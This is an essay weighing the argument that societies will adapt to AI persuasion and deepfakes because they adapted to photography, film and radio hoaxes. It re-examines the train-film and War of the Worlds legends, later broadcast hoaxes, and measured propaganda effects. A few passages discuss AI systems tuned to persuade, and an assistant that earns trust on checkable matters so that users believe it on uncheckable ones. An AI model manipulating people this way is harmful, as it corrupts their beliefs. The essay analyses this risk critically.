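# Did societies adapt to deceptive new media, and will they adapt to AI persuasion?

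## The argument from past media and the meanings of adaptation

Photography, film, radio and digital photo editing each raised fears that people would lose the ability to tell what is true. Two kinds of artificial intelligence have revived that fear. Image and video generators can produce deepfakes, which are fabricated or altered recordings realistic enough to pass for genuine ones. Chatbots that run on large language models, which learn to write from enormous quantities of text, can tailor their arguments to a person and keep arguing for as long as that person will listen. Both can leave people with false beliefs.

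A common reply to worries about AI persuasion is the argument from past media, which holds that societies will adjust to persuasive AI because they adjusted to earlier deceptive media. On this view, people fell for the earlier media for a while, then became harder to fool, and the predicted disaster never arrived.

1. New media deceived people at first.
2. People, or the institutions around them, then adjusted.
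3. The lasting harm was small.
4. Persuasive AI resembles the earlier media in the ways that matter.
5. So it is reasonable to expect people and institutions to adjust to persuasive AI as well.

The premises depend on one another more than the list suggests. If early audiences never really fell for the new medium, that would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that they learned, since they had made no mistake to learn from. Small lasting harm supports the conclusion only if adjustment kept the harm small. The old fakes may instead have been too expensive and too rare to do much damage, in which case we can learn little from the record about a technology that makes fakes cheap.

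### Who makes the argument, and how strongly

Jeffrey Westling's *Deep Fakes* (2019), an article on the technology site Techdirt, gives the fullest version of the argument from past media. Westling, a policy associate at the free-market R Street Institute, opposed early proposals to legislate on deepfakes and cited Photoshop as a precedent. In 1990, the year Adobe released the photo-editing program, Newsweek warned that China's leaders, or anyone else with something to hide, would no longer have to worry about photographers. Westling argues that the crisis never came because society "caught on and adapted to the technology".

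Westling argues that people adapted because bad or scandalous fakes taught them what photo-editing software could do. In June 1994 Time darkened O.J. Simpson's mugshot for its cover while Newsweek ran the original, and the two magazines sat side by side on the shelves. Retouched fashion covers, and the health warnings about eating disorders that followed, taught the same lesson to families across the country. Once people knew that photographs could be altered, they turned to other indicators, such as whether they trusted the publisher. That gave publishers a reputation to protect, and in 2003 the Los Angeles Times quickly fired a reporter who had altered photographs of the Iraq War. All this happened without major legislation, and Westling expects people to adapt to deepfakes in the same way, by learning from clumsy fakes made with phone apps.

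The story is plausible, but it is supported by only a handful of anecdotes. Westling gives no measurement of whether anyone became better at judging photographs. He even quotes Fred Ritchin, a former picture editor of The New York Times Magazine, who holds that trust in photography has eroded for decades, and a general loss of trust is hard to count as success. The mechanism also only works if people can discover that an image is fake. Readers learned from the Simpson cover because the real picture was next to it. Westling grants that deepfakes are easier to make than Photoshop forgeries and that the internet spreads them faster, but he remains confident.

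The website Human Progress builds on Westling's article and extends the claim to every new technology, arguing that "norms change, we adapt". An article in The Conversation holds that audiences become literate in each new medium and "don't get caught out twice". Its examples include the 1895 train film and the 1938 *War of the Worlds* broadcast. But the article admits that press accounts of these episodes were exaggerated to some extent, which weakens the evidence that people ever needed to learn. It also admits that the difference between real and fake may become imperceptible this time, which makes the past cases less comparable to AI.

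Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a much more hedged version of this argument in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037* of May 2023. Senator Josh Hawley had asked about models that predict public opinion and could help campaigns or foreign governments steer voters. Altman called this one of his greatest concerns. He said that people "are able to adapt quite quickly" and gave Photoshop as his example, but added, "This will be like that, but on steroids." He wanted company policies, regulation and public education to deal with it, whereas Westling uses the same precedent to argue against legislation.

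The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes makes the most modest use of the historical record. *Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) mostly argues for concern, but it mentions in passing that people have been able to fake photographic evidence for a while without causing much harm. It also gives Barnes's impression that most past worries about epistemic decline, in which a society gets worse at finding out what is true, were wrong. Barnes concludes only that people should ask for somewhat more evidence before they treat AI persuasion as a serious problem. That seems a fair inference, and it doesn't depend on whether societies adapted, because a series of false alarms is a reason to doubt the next one whatever made the earlier ones false.

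Westling's argument needs more than that, and the main doubt is that AI may learn to persuade faster than its audience learns to resist. Developers can train a language model on its failed attempts at persuasion, whereas Photoshop did not become more deceptive each time it failed to deceive someone. Barnes points out that persuasion suits machine learning unusually well, because conversations are short and feedback is plentiful. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations with people who then report their opinions. Barnes also says this feedback is imperfect, since the opinions people report right after a chat may not be the ones they later hold or act on. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, expects defences to improve too, with only a moderate loss overall.

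The same doubt applies to the claim that past harm was small. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* describes the Twitter operation that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran in 2016. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and it had no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. The paper attributes the limited reach to human labour, blunt messaging and slow iteration, all limits that language models remove. If the paper is right, the operation failed because its methods were weak, so its failure is little evidence that the public can resist persuasion.

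Another problem with using Photoshop as the model case is that people could fall back on video and audio when still images became easy to alter. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), the philosopher Regina Rini doubts that anything comparable remains, though 3D video might serve for a time. Photoshop is also a precedent for forgery rather than persuasion. Someone whose chatbot talks them into a bad idea may know that they are talking to a machine and may have seen no forged picture, so learning to suspect images would not help them.

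### Five things people call adaptation

For the argument from past media to work, adaptation has to mean a lasting change in people or institutions that reduces the harm a deceptive medium does. But writers use the word for at least five different things, and evidence of one is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

It helps to compare each with calibration, which means relying on a source as much as its reliability warrants. If a news site is right nine times out of ten, a calibrated reader gives its next story about a 90% chance of being right. A reader who believes everything on the site, or nothing on it, is badly calibrated.

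| What changes | Example | Is it calibration? |
|---|---|---|
| People detect fakes | A viewer sees shadows falling in two directions and rejects the picture | Yes, for as long as the skill works |
| People discount a whole medium | A voter stops believing any video of a politician | Only if video has become that unreliable |
| People move their trust to known sources | A reader believes a war photograph because of the newspaper that printed it | Yes, if the newspaper's reputation matches its accuracy |
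| Institutions build rules | An editor fires a journalist for altering a photograph | Not by itself, but it gives readers something that deserves their trust |
| People cease to worry | Phone owners stop asking how much of a snapshot the software made up | No |

When people hear that the public will learn, most probably picture it learning to detect fakes. Detection looks like the least durable of the five. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reviews research in which people often did no better than chance at telling the best deepfake images from authentic ones. They tended to go by the source, the platform or the accompanying text, and rarely looked at lighting or shadows. Even successful detection may not be enough, because labelling an image as AI-generated does not necessarily stop it from persuading.

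Distrusting a whole medium protects people from its lies but also leads them to reject true things it conveys. A law review article, also called *Deep Fakes*, named one form of this problem the "liar's dividend", meaning that a guilty person can dismiss a real recording once everyone knows that recordings can be fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), on the conflict in Sudan, distinguishes deepfakes, which get people to believe something false, from the mere suspicion of deepfakes, which gives people grounds to reject something true.

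Moving trust to known sources avoids much of that drawback, and it is the change that Westling's account really depends on. In The Decoder's *Instagram CEO argues humans must override their instinct to trust*, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, says that people should start from scepticism and then look at who is sharing something and why, a shift he expects to take years. But source-based trust requires trustworthy sources, and it is hard to practise in Sudan, where trust in institutions is weak and information is heavily controlled. Reputation can also mislead. Barnes imagines an AI assistant whose users believe it on matters they can't check because it has been reliable on the everyday matters they can check.

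Rules and institutions have the advantage that they can protect even people who have learned nothing. Mosseri suggests that camera makers could cryptographically sign each image at capture, so that a platform could verify real photographs instead of hunting for fakes. But somebody has to do that work, and the phrase "society adapted" makes choices such as a newspaper's decision to enforce a standard sound automatic. Where institutions did the adjusting, forecasting adaptation to AI means forecasting what companies, editors and governments will choose to do.

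The last meaning of adaptation is that people stop worrying. In August 2025 an interviewer asked Altman how people would work out what was real. According to PetaPixel's *Sam Altman Says AI Images Are Just a Continuation of Photos* (2025), he mentioned cryptographic signatures and deciding whom to trust, but he expected a gradual convergence, in which the threshold for counting something as real "will just keep moving". His example was the iPhone photo, which software has already improved before anyone looks at it. This may well be harmless for holiday snapshots, but not for a video of a bribe, because a public that no longer asks whether the video is real is as easy to deceive as before. The alarmed headlines stop in both cases, so a panic that died down is poor evidence that anyone adapted.

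### Warier or more discerning?

Researchers who find, even in a careful survey, that people believe fewer falsehoods than they did ten years ago can misread the change. People may have become better at telling true from false, an ability known as discrimination, or they may have become more inclined to disbelieve everything, which is a change in response bias (the general tendency to believe or disbelieve content, whether or not it is true). To separate the two, researchers have to ask about true items as well as false ones.

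The standard tool is signal detection theory. It assumes that every claim strikes a person as more or less plausible, that true claims seem more plausible on average, and that the person believes whatever comes above some threshold. Picture two overlapping bell curves, one for false claims and one, a little to the right, for true claims. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between their peaks:

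d′ = z(true items believed) − z(false items believed)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% becomes about −1. Moving the threshold changes both proportions but not the distance between the curves. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) measures the threshold with a related formula, c = −0.5 × [z(true items believed) + z(false items believed)]. A higher c means more disbelief of true and false items alike.

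Suppose that, over several years, a population's belief in true items falls from 70% to 55% and its belief in false items falls from 40% to 25%.

| | True items believed | False items believed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 40% | 0.52 − (−0.25) ≈ 0.78 | −0.14 |
| After | 55% | 25% | 0.13 − (−0.67) ≈ 0.80 | +0.27 |

Belief in falsehoods has dropped by 15 points, almost entirely because people have raised their threshold for believing any claim. Their ability to tell true claims from false ones, measured by d′, has hardly changed.

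Whether this wariness is worth having depends on how much of what people see is false. If 90 of every 100 items are true, this population used to misjudge 31 of them and now misjudges 43, because the additional truths it rejects far outnumber the additional lies it catches. If half the items are false, it misjudges 35, as before. If 90 are false, its errors fall from 39 to 27.

Experiments have found something close to the invented case. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong social media posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, with a control group. In the United States, news coverage that didn't mention how limited the problem is lowered belief in false claims by about 0.14 on a four-point scale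 and in true claims by about 0.13. Only the fact-checks improved Americans' ability to tell true claims from false ones. None of the interventions did so in Poland, and the effects on belief in Hong Kong were not statistically significant. The American effects had disappeared a week later, so they hardly count as lasting adaptation.

A consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, cautions that such general scepticism may partly be an artefact of study design, for instance when participants see more false items than true ones. An excess of false items does not explain the scepticism that Hoes and colleagues found, because they asked about three true statements and two false ones.

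Counting only false beliefs can also hide differences in how well people tell true claims from false ones. In one of their two studies, Hubeny and colleagues showed Americans political headlines, and participants believed on average 28% of the false ones and 46% of the true ones. In the other, a mostly British group judged statements about COVID-19 vaccines and believed 24% of the false ones and 66% of the true ones. Based on those averages, discrimination (d′) is about 0.5 for the political headlines and 1.1 for the vaccine statements. Discrimination and the general tendency to call news true are also associated with different factors. *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 31 studies, linked analytical thinking to better discrimination and familiarity with a headline to a greater tendency to call news true.

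People judging news headlines tend to be more sceptical than credulous. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations, and their errors leaned modestly towards disbelief. Pfänder and Altay find more room to improve people's acceptance of true news than their rejection of false news. Fact-checkers had already found the false items to be false, so the result may not carry over to a chatbot arguing its case.

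## Audience panics that were exaggerated and some that were real

The first premise of the argument from past media is that new media deceived their early audiences. People usually support it with two stories. In one, the first cinema-goers ran from a film of an approaching train. In the other, Americans fled into the streets in 1938 because a radio play convinced them that Martians were invading New Jersey. Historians who checked the records found much less panic than the stories describe. But broadcasts in Ecuador in 1949 and in Georgia in 2010 did cause serious alarm, and neither audience was new to the medium.

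### The train film

The Lumière brothers gave their first commercial film show on December 28, 1895, at the Grand Café in Paris. One of their best-known films, about fifty seconds long, shows a train pulling into a station. According to legend, the audience ran because they thought the locomotive would burst out of the screen. In *Lumière's Arrival of the Train*, the film historian Loiperdinger (2004) found this story in film histories, *Der Spiegel* and even the German railway's customer magazine, but he found no reports of a panic from the time.

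Loiperdinger found no record of a panic at the Lumière brothers' Grand Café shows in the Paris police files or the brothers' published letters, and the large literature on the shows cites no press report of one. Ludwig Stollwerck, a Cologne chocolate manufacturer who came to Paris in March 1896 to buy the German licence, described a hall of about 12 by 8 metres with 180 seats, at the bottom of "some rather steep and unpleasant stairs". A new show began every half hour, so the next audience queued at the door while one watched, and the organisers had to hire guards to hold the crowd back. Missing records often prove little, but Loiperdinger argues that people fleeing up those stairs would inevitably have injured one another, and that the police and the newspapers would have noticed.

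The picture was also a poor imitation of a train. Loiperdinger has shown films on an original Lumière projector, which throws an image about eight feet wide and five feet high. The image flickers heavily because the shutter cuts off the light each time the film moves on. At the Grand Café the projector rattled right behind the audience, and the film had no colour or sound. The projectionist showed each film as a still picture before he began to crank, so people had already been looking at a photograph of a station when the train began to move.

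The legend that audiences panicked at a film of an approaching train seems to have grown out of a figure of speech. The physicist Félix Regnault wrote in L'Illustration, the leading magazine in Paris, that the locomotive looked small at first and then immense, "as if it were going to crush the audience". Ottomar Volkmer, president of the Vienna Photographic Society, wrote something very similar. The Russian writer Maxim Gorky warned his readers that the train seemed about to turn them into a sack of torn flesh, but added that it was only "a train of shadows". None of the three mistook the film for a train, and Regnault also complained about the spots and the jitter. Later writers repeated the comparison without the "as if". Showmen had already exploited the idea. For one publicity stunt in New York, paramedics stood at the entrance with a stretcher.

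By 1901 film-makers were treating the story as a joke. That year the British film-maker Robert W. Paul made a comedy about a countryman who sees a train on the screen and runs away, and several others copied it, including Edwin S. Porter in 1902. The joke works only if viewers know that the train can't hit them. Regnault, Volkmer and Gorky already knew this when they first saw moving pictures, which is evidence against the idea that audiences had needed the previous five years to learn it. Three educated writers can't speak for everyone in the hall, but nothing in their accounts suggests that the people around them thought otherwise.

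The best evidence that early film audiences did panic comes from Gustav Schönwald, who worked as a projectionist in Berlin's first film parlour in the spring of 1896. He recalled that people cried out when a horse reared and left their seats because they thought a train would run into the hall. Schönwald was an eyewitness, but he wrote this in 1916, after comedies had made the image of a panicking audience familiar, and Loiperdinger reads it as nostalgia for a more innocent age.

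Loiperdinger allows that the film may well have unsettled people. The train is braking as it arrives, but its image grows so quickly that it seems to speed up, an effect new to some viewers. The Paris evidence only rules out a stampede, since police files wouldn't mention people flinching. But people can flinch without believing they are in danger. Loiperdinger cites the film scholar Tom Gunning, who compares the experience to a roller coaster, where passengers scream even though they know they are safe.

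Popular accounts also get the date wrong, since the 1895 premiere did not include a train film. The first mention of one is in a Lyon newspaper of January 26, 1896, and Louis Lumière shot the version people now watch in the summer of 1897.

### How many people heard *The War of the Worlds*

On October 30, 1938, the American radio network CBS broadcast an adaptation of H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds*. Orson Welles, its director and star, presented the first part as news bulletins interrupting a music programme. Some listeners thought the bulletins were real and telephoned the police, newspapers and radio stations. The next morning, newspapers reported a nationwide panic on their front pages.

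Most later accounts repeat figures from *The Invasion from Mars*, a 1940 study of the broadcast by the Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril. *Radio*, Time's review of the book, gives the figures as 6 million people who heard the play, 1.7 million who believed it was news and 1.2 million who were frightened.

The media historian Michael Socolow explained where these numbers came from in a 2008 essay, reproduced in Serendip's *Notes Towards Day 27 (Tues, Apr. 24)*. Six weeks after the broadcast, George Gallup's polling organisation asked a national sample whether they had heard it, and 12% said yes. Of those, 28% said they had taken the play for real news, and about 70% of that group said it had frightened or disturbed them. The 12% figure would mean an audience of almost 12 million. Socolow considers that certainly too high, because slightly less than 4 million people had tuned in to the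 same series the week before. Cantril settled on 6 million as a "conservative estimate".

Twenty-eight percent of 6 million is about 1.7 million, and 70% of that is about 1.2 million. The 1.2 million frightened listeners are therefore part of the 1.7 million, and both numbers depend on the guess of 6 million.

A telephone survey that night suggests a much smaller audience. It reached 5,000 households, of which about 2% were listening to Welles, according to Fischer (2016) in the Library of Congress's magazine. Snopes attributes the figure to the C. E. Hooper ratings service, but Socolow's essay says that Hooper didn't rate the programme because it had no sponsor. Both could be right if Hooper ran the survey but issued no regular rating for the series. The marketing columnist White, drawing on a book by the historian A. Brad Schwartz, puts Welles's share at 3.6% of the radio audience, against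 34.7% for a rival show.

The table applies the poll's 28% and 70% to each estimate of the audience, taking the American population as about 130 million.

| Basis of the estimate | Listeners | Took it for news | Frightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% in the telephone survey that night | 2.6 million | 0.7 million | 0.5 million |
| Audience of the series a week earlier | just under 4 million | 1.1 million | 0.8 million |
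| Cantril's estimate | 6 million | 1.7 million | 1.2 million |
| 12% in the poll six weeks later | almost 12 million | 3.4 million | 2.4 million |

The two surveys conflict partly because they measured different things. Hooper's callers asked who was listening when they called, so they missed anyone who tuned in later or had already switched off. They also missed every household without a telephone, which matters because Cantril found that the poor were among the listeners most likely to be frightened. The poll may have counted too many listeners, because it came after six weeks of publicity. Cantril admitted that some people might have heard so much about the broadcast that they reported hearing it. The true audience was probably between the two estimates, but the telephone survey has the great advantage of not relying on memory.

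The 28% figure is also unreliable. Cantril thought it was too low because many people would have been ashamed to admit their gullibility to an interviewer. Socolow replies that Cantril was explaining away data he disliked. Embarrassment is a reasonable concern after six weeks of jokes about gullible listeners, but nobody can tell from that how much to raise the figure. The figure also includes answers from people who only imagined they had heard the play, and nobody knows whether those answers raised or lowered it.

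Frank Stanton, a CBS researcher, commissioned a survey that may have been better. He wrote the questionnaire on the night of the broadcast and had interviewers in the field the next morning. *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars* (Pooley and Socolow, 2013) explains that he hired Hooper Holmes, an insurance-interviewing company that had no connection to the ratings firm and did not rely on telephones alone. Stanton never published the results, though Cantril used them in his book. If CBS still has the original data, scholars can't access them.

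### What the newspapers stood to gain

Even the largest figure in the table falls far short of a national panic. By Cantril's own numbers, about four in five listeners were not frightened. The media scholar W. Joseph Campbell, writing in the BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic*, adds that being "frightened" or "disturbed" is not the same as being panic-stricken. Newspapers claimed that thousands or even millions of Americans were terrified, but most of them printed wire-service reports that generalised from a few anecdotes. The newspapers reported no deaths or serious injuries, and Slate (2013) found that none had reported a verified suicide. Emergency rooms had no surge in patients, according to Socolow's essay, and Life magazine staged the famous picture of a farmer with a gun, ready to shoot Martians.

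Newspapers had a motive to exaggerate the panic. Radio had taken much of their advertising during the Depression and had begun to compete with them for news. Bunk's *The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic* excerpts an article by Jefferson Pooley and Socolow, who argue that the press used the Welles affair to persuade advertisers and regulators that radio was irresponsible. The New York Times ran an editorial called "Terror by Radio", and the newspaper industry's trade journal questioned whether radio was competent to handle news.

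The newspapers' motive doesn't prove that they acted in bad faith. Reporters that night had some evidence of panic, because anxious callers were ringing police stations and newsrooms, and telephone lines jammed in New York and a few other cities. According to Schwartz's Smithsonian magazine article *The Infamous “War of the Worlds” Radio Broadcast Was a Magnificent Fluke*, these calls convinced many journalists that hysteria had broken out. But a sensible person who was unsure whether Martians had landed might call the police to check, and the newspapers counted such callers as people who had believed the story.

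Researchers also had something to gain. Cantril and his colleague Paul Lazarsfeld ran a radio research project that had few finished publications when its grant was coming up for renewal, and Pooley and Socolow describe the two men scrambling for money to study the panic. Cantril's vivid stories came from interviews with 135 people, all from New Jersey, whom the interviewers had found on their own initiative. More than 100 were already known to have been upset. Cantril never claimed that this was a fair sample, but readers remembered his stories without the caveat. Some people still believe the legend. *Orson Welles's "War of the Worlds" Radio Broadcast*, an article on the university history site Origins, describes thousands of people fleeing their homes with towels over their mouths.

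### Was almost nobody fooled?

Pooley and Socolow went to the other extreme in their Slate article and wrote that "almost nobody was fooled". That is hard to reconcile with an essay Socolow wrote five years earlier, in which he used the 28% figure to show that about three out of four listeners knew the play was fiction. If so, about one in four were fooled for a while, which is some 700,000 people even for the smallest audience in the table. The Slate article's claim is much more convincing if "fooled" means frightened enough to run away.

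Schwartz has the best evidence on how people behaved. He read 1,974 surviving letters about the broadcast, most from a collection that University of Michigan Library's *War of the Worlds Fan Mail* has since put online, and the rest from the files of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the broadcasting regulator. White reports that almost three quarters came from people who had not been frightened. Six writers said they had fled their homes, and at least thirteen more had been ready to, according to Reason's *Fake News and False Memories*, Socolow's review of Schwartz's book. The number of letters was not especially large for the time, as a single episode of the horror series *Lights Out* had once drawn 50,000.

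The letters are good evidence that few listeners fled, but they can't show how few, because people who write to a broadcaster or a regulator are not a representative sample of the audience. Many of them wrote to praise Welles or to complain about the stupidity of other listeners. Pooley and Socolow (2018), in *When Historians Traffic in Fake News*, conclude that fewer than 50 Americans panicked enough to run outside, but the letters don't support such a precise figure. If one listener in 20,000 had fled, that would be 200 people in an audience of 4 million, and most of them might never have written to anyone.

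The letters also leave a sizeable minority, roughly 500 writers, who did feel some fear. What these people did next matters more for the question of adaptation than how many of them there were. Herta Herzog, who conducted the first in-depth interviews with frightened listeners, noticed how much depended on what she called "checking up", and Cantril made this the centre of his book. As PsyBlog's *Invasion From Mars* describes, he sorted listeners into four groups by whether and how they had checked:

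- Some noticed from the play itself that it could not be real. An eleven-year-old girl recognised Welles's voice from his crime series, *The Shadow*. Others could have noticed that the Martians conquered the planet in under 40 minutes.
- Some compared the broadcast with another source and found out that it was a play.
- Some tried to check and went on believing.
- Some never checked.

Listeners who tried to check whether the Martian invasion was real did better with sources that the broadcast could not have affected, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Professor Hadley Cantril Studied Hysteria After 'War of the Worlds'*. Trying another station worked well, since every station would have reported a real invasion. Phoning a friend was a poor check because the friend might have been listening to the same play or have heard about the Martians from someone who was.

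In *The Invasion from Mars*, a 1940 review of Cantril's book that the Orwell Society republished in 2025, George Orwell found it astonishing that, of 250 people who had taken the play for a news bulletin, over a third made no attempt to verify it. But up to two thirds did try, so many listeners were not helpless even while they believed the invasion was real. Pooley and Socolow (2013) similarly point out that most of Cantril's analysis is about why the same broadcast affected listeners so differently, although textbooks cite the book as the classic case of a medium injecting beliefs into a passive public.

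### Two hoaxes that did more damage

The worst disaster caused by a *War of the Worlds* broadcast took place in Ecuador. On February 12, 1949, Radio Quito interrupted a music programme with news that Martians had landed near the capital. Actors imitated government officials, and the script named real places close to the city. People poured into the streets. When the station announced that the invasion was only a play, part of the crowd set fire to its building, which also housed the newspaper El Comercio, with staff still inside. Reports of the death toll range from 6 to about 20.

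Belief in Martians led to these deaths only indirectly. The killing began after the station had corrected the belief, when people who had been terrified learned that someone had frightened them for entertainment. Measures of how many people believe a falsehood, and for how long, would miss this kind of harm.

On March 13, 2010, the Georgian television channel Imedi, which was close to the government, broadcast a simulated news report of about half an hour in which Russian tanks were advancing on the capital, Tbilisi, and President Mikheil Saakashvili was dead. Imedi explained at the start that this was a simulation of what might happen, but did not repeat the explanation in a caption during the report. It used real footage from the war of August 2008, when Russian forces had invaded. So many frightened viewers called the emergency services and relatives that mobile networks struggled to cope.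 The alarm was real and widespread, though reports that people died of heart attacks because of the broadcast are disputed.

### What explains who was fooled

| | How plausible was it? | Why trust the source? | Disclaimer | Age of the medium | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train film, 1896 | An ordinary event, but plainly a picture | A show with paid admission | None needed | Months | No recorded panic |
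| United States, 1938 | Martians, during a war scare | National network, main source of news | At the start, then after almost 40 minutes | About two decades | A minority believed it, very few fled |
| Quito, 1949 | Martians, at real local places | Station tied to a leading newspaper | Apparently none before the play | About two decades | Riot, 6 to about 20 dead |
| Georgia, 2010 | A repeat of a recent invasion | Major national channel | At the start only | More than half a century | Widespread alarm, disputed deaths |

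Across the four cases in the table, deception tended to cause more trouble when the medium was older. If audiences grew harder to fool as a medium aged, the train film would have caused the most trouble and Imedi the least. Four cases are too few to show that old media are more dangerous, but they are enough to show that familiarity with a medium doesn't protect people by itself.

One piece of evidence from the 1938 *War of the Worlds* broadcast suggests that familiarity with a medium helps people avoid being deceived by it. Of the letters that Schwartz studied, 24 were definitely from people under eighteen, and only five of those writers had believed the play. *America's original fake-news outrage* (Salon, 2015), an extract from Schwartz's book, suggests that children saw through it because they knew radio better than their parents did. But 24 letters are very few, and children who write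 to Orson Welles are likely to be his fans. These children had also followed Buck Rogers's adventures on Mars and were expecting a Halloween prank, so they may have seen through the play because they knew the genre.

The play was also more convincing to people who were familiar with radio. Campbell points out that Americans had got used to bulletins interrupting programmes during the European war scare of that summer and autumn. Welles copied the form. Regular listeners also knew that dramas paused for station identification on the half hour and that breaking news did not. This play continued past the half hour without a pause, which Schwartz thinks made listeners who were already fooled even surer that it was real. The actor who played the reporter had listened repeatedly to a recording of the Hindenburg airship disaster, and another actor imitated President Roosevelt's voice.

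Plausibility helps to explain the reaction in Georgia, where viewers had lived through a real invasion nineteen months earlier. It explains less of the reaction to the Martian broadcasts. Some American listeners in 1938 decided that the attackers must really be Germans or Japanese, which made the story easier to believe, but Orwell notes that most of those deceived believed in the Martians. The deadliest reaction was in Quito, where the story was absurd. Presenting the story as a news bulletin seems to have made it plausible in a way that it would never have been as a rumour.

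Welles's 1938 radio play could deceive listeners because they trusted the news. Orwell points out that they had to believe both that the play was a news bulletin and that news bulletins can be taken as truthful. Only the first belief was a mistake. The second was sensible, since radio bulletins were generally accurate. If the public had responded to Welles by distrusting all radio news, fake bulletins would have fooled fewer people, but the public would have been worse informed about real threats such as Hitler. The Lumière audience, by contrast, had bought tickets to see a new kind of picture, and nobody had promised them news.

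But trust in the station can't explain everything, because people who believed CBS and people who saw through it were listening to the same network. The missed disclaimer explains most of the difference. According to a University of Sydney (2018) page on Cantril's study, people disturbed by the broadcast had "invariably" missed the introduction and had missed or misunderstood the station break. "Invariably" is too strong, since Orwell mentions a few people who knew at first that it was a play and still came to believe it. Tuning in late didn't make the mistake inevitable either. According to a National Archives article reposted by Brewminate, an estimated 40 to 50% of listeners tuned in late. Even if all of the 28% who believed the play were latecomers, at least three in ten latecomers worked out the truth.

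So a listener in 1938 was generally fooled only after missing the announcement and then either not checking or checking badly. Cantril found that better-educated people were more likely to check successfully, and that insecure and worried people were more likely to believe. In Georgia, too, viewers who tuned in after the opening notice saw nothing on the screen to show that the report was fake. The broadcaster could easily have prevented much of this by repeating the notice, but a viewer who had just turned on the set and heard that the president was dead had no comparably easy way to avoid being fooled.

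### Later calm is not evidence of learning

The two favourite stories of audience panic, about the train film and Welles's radio play, are not evidence that people learned to be less gullible. The first film audiences seem not to have been gullible to begin with, so the calm of today's audiences at far more realistic trains doesn't show that they learned. Most people who heard Welles also knew they were listening to a play, and radio plays may have stopped making headlines simply because few broadcasters have tried the trick since. Early audiences were sometimes deceived, though. Some people believed in spirit and fairy photographs, and some radio propaganda had measurable effects.

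The minority who were fooled are a better test of whether people adapt, because they had something to learn. Newspapers around the world covered the Welles broadcast, and exposing a fake that publicly is supposed to teach people to recognize the next one. Yet just over ten years later, the same story in the same format set off a riot in Quito. Perhaps few people there had heard about the American broadcast, or few had thought of it as a lesson about their own station. The Georgians of 2010 had grown up with television, but Imedi still deceived many of them by imitating the kind of report they had good reason to believe.

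## Measured effects of propaganda, advertising and fraud over time

The argument from past media also requires that deceptive media did little lasting harm and that audiences became harder to influence. Stories of panic are poor evidence on either point, because propaganda can change how people vote or whom they attack without causing panic. Economists have measured some of these effects for radio.

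The effects of media on opinion are hard to measure mainly because people choose what to listen to. If a radio preacher's listeners vote differently from their neighbours, he may have persuaded them, or they may have tuned in because they already agreed with him. To separate these explanations, researchers can compare similar places that happened to get good or bad reception because of geography. For example, a ridge between a transmitter and a town weakens the signal whatever the town's politics.

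### German radio before and after Hitler took power

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared predicted radio signal strength across Germany with election results. Before 1933, political broadcasts mostly favoured the government and opposed the Nazis, and Nazi support grew less where reception was better. Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933, and his party took control of broadcasting. In the election of March 5, the Nazis won more votes where reception was better.

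The effect of radio reversed in about five weeks, although Germans had been listening to it for almost ten years. Any resistance they had gained from that experience didn't stop the new broadcasts from working. Their prior beliefs mattered more. Under the dictatorship, radio propaganda encouraged attacks on Jews and denunciations where antisemitism had a long history, but seems to have backfired where antisemitism had been weak.

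The study's main weakness is that it compares places rather than people. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) explains why such designs need care. An area's vote can shift because people who received the message changed their minds, because a few enthusiasts persuaded their neighbours, or because violence kept opponents at home. Violence is a serious concern for March 1933, when the Nazis already controlled the government, but it could have produced the reversal only if it was worse in places with good reception.

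Selb and Munzert's own results count against the idea that Nazi propaganda was irresistible. They collected data on 455 public appearances that Hitler made between March 1927 and March 1933, to a total audience of at least 4.5 million. They matched areas he visited with areas he had been about as likely to visit but did not, left out neighbouring areas that the speeches might also have affected, and compared the changes in the Nazi vote. The speeches made a negligible difference, except in the presidential runoff of April 1932, which followed an unusually short, intense and one-sided campaign.

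Comparing counties can't detect an effect that reached all of them, such as one from national newspapers. Even so, the Nazi Party rose from under 3% of the vote in 1928 to over 37% in July 1932 with little measurable help from Hitler's visits and while radio was working against it. The German evidence suggests that propaganda works best when one side has the channel almost to itself. That would also explain why some campaigns fail even when the audience hasn't learned to resist them.

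### Father Coughlin and the persuasion rate

Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, began broadcasting sermons in 1926 and turned to politics after the Depression began. By the mid-1930s he had about 30 million listeners a week. He first supported President Franklin Roosevelt, then fiercely opposed him and helped found a third party for the 1936 election. By the late 1930s he was broadcasting openly antisemitic material, and his newspaper serialised the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery purporting to record a Jewish plan for world domination.

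In *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, Wang (2021) estimated how Coughlin's radio broadcasts affected Roosevelt's vote. Hills weakened the signal in some counties, so Wang compared counties that would have received the same signal without hills. Where the actual signal was one standard deviation stronger, Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote was 2.4 percentage points lower. Stations that didn't carry Coughlin had no such effect. Wang also followed the same counties from 1932 to 1936, while Coughlin was turning against Roosevelt, and found consistent results.

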